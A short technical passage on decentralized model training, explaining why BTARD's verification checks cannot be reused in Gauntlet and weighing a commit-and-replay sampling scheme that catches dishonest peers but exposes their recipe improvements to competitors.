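A network can't add BTARD's checks to Gauntlet unchanged, because a peer that improved the recipe, as Gauntlet allows, would fail them. The network could instead have each peer commit to the recipe and data it used, then replay a random sample of updates according to those recipes. That would catch peers who lied about their work, but peers would have to reveal their improvements to whoever checked their updates, and competitors might copy the improvements.
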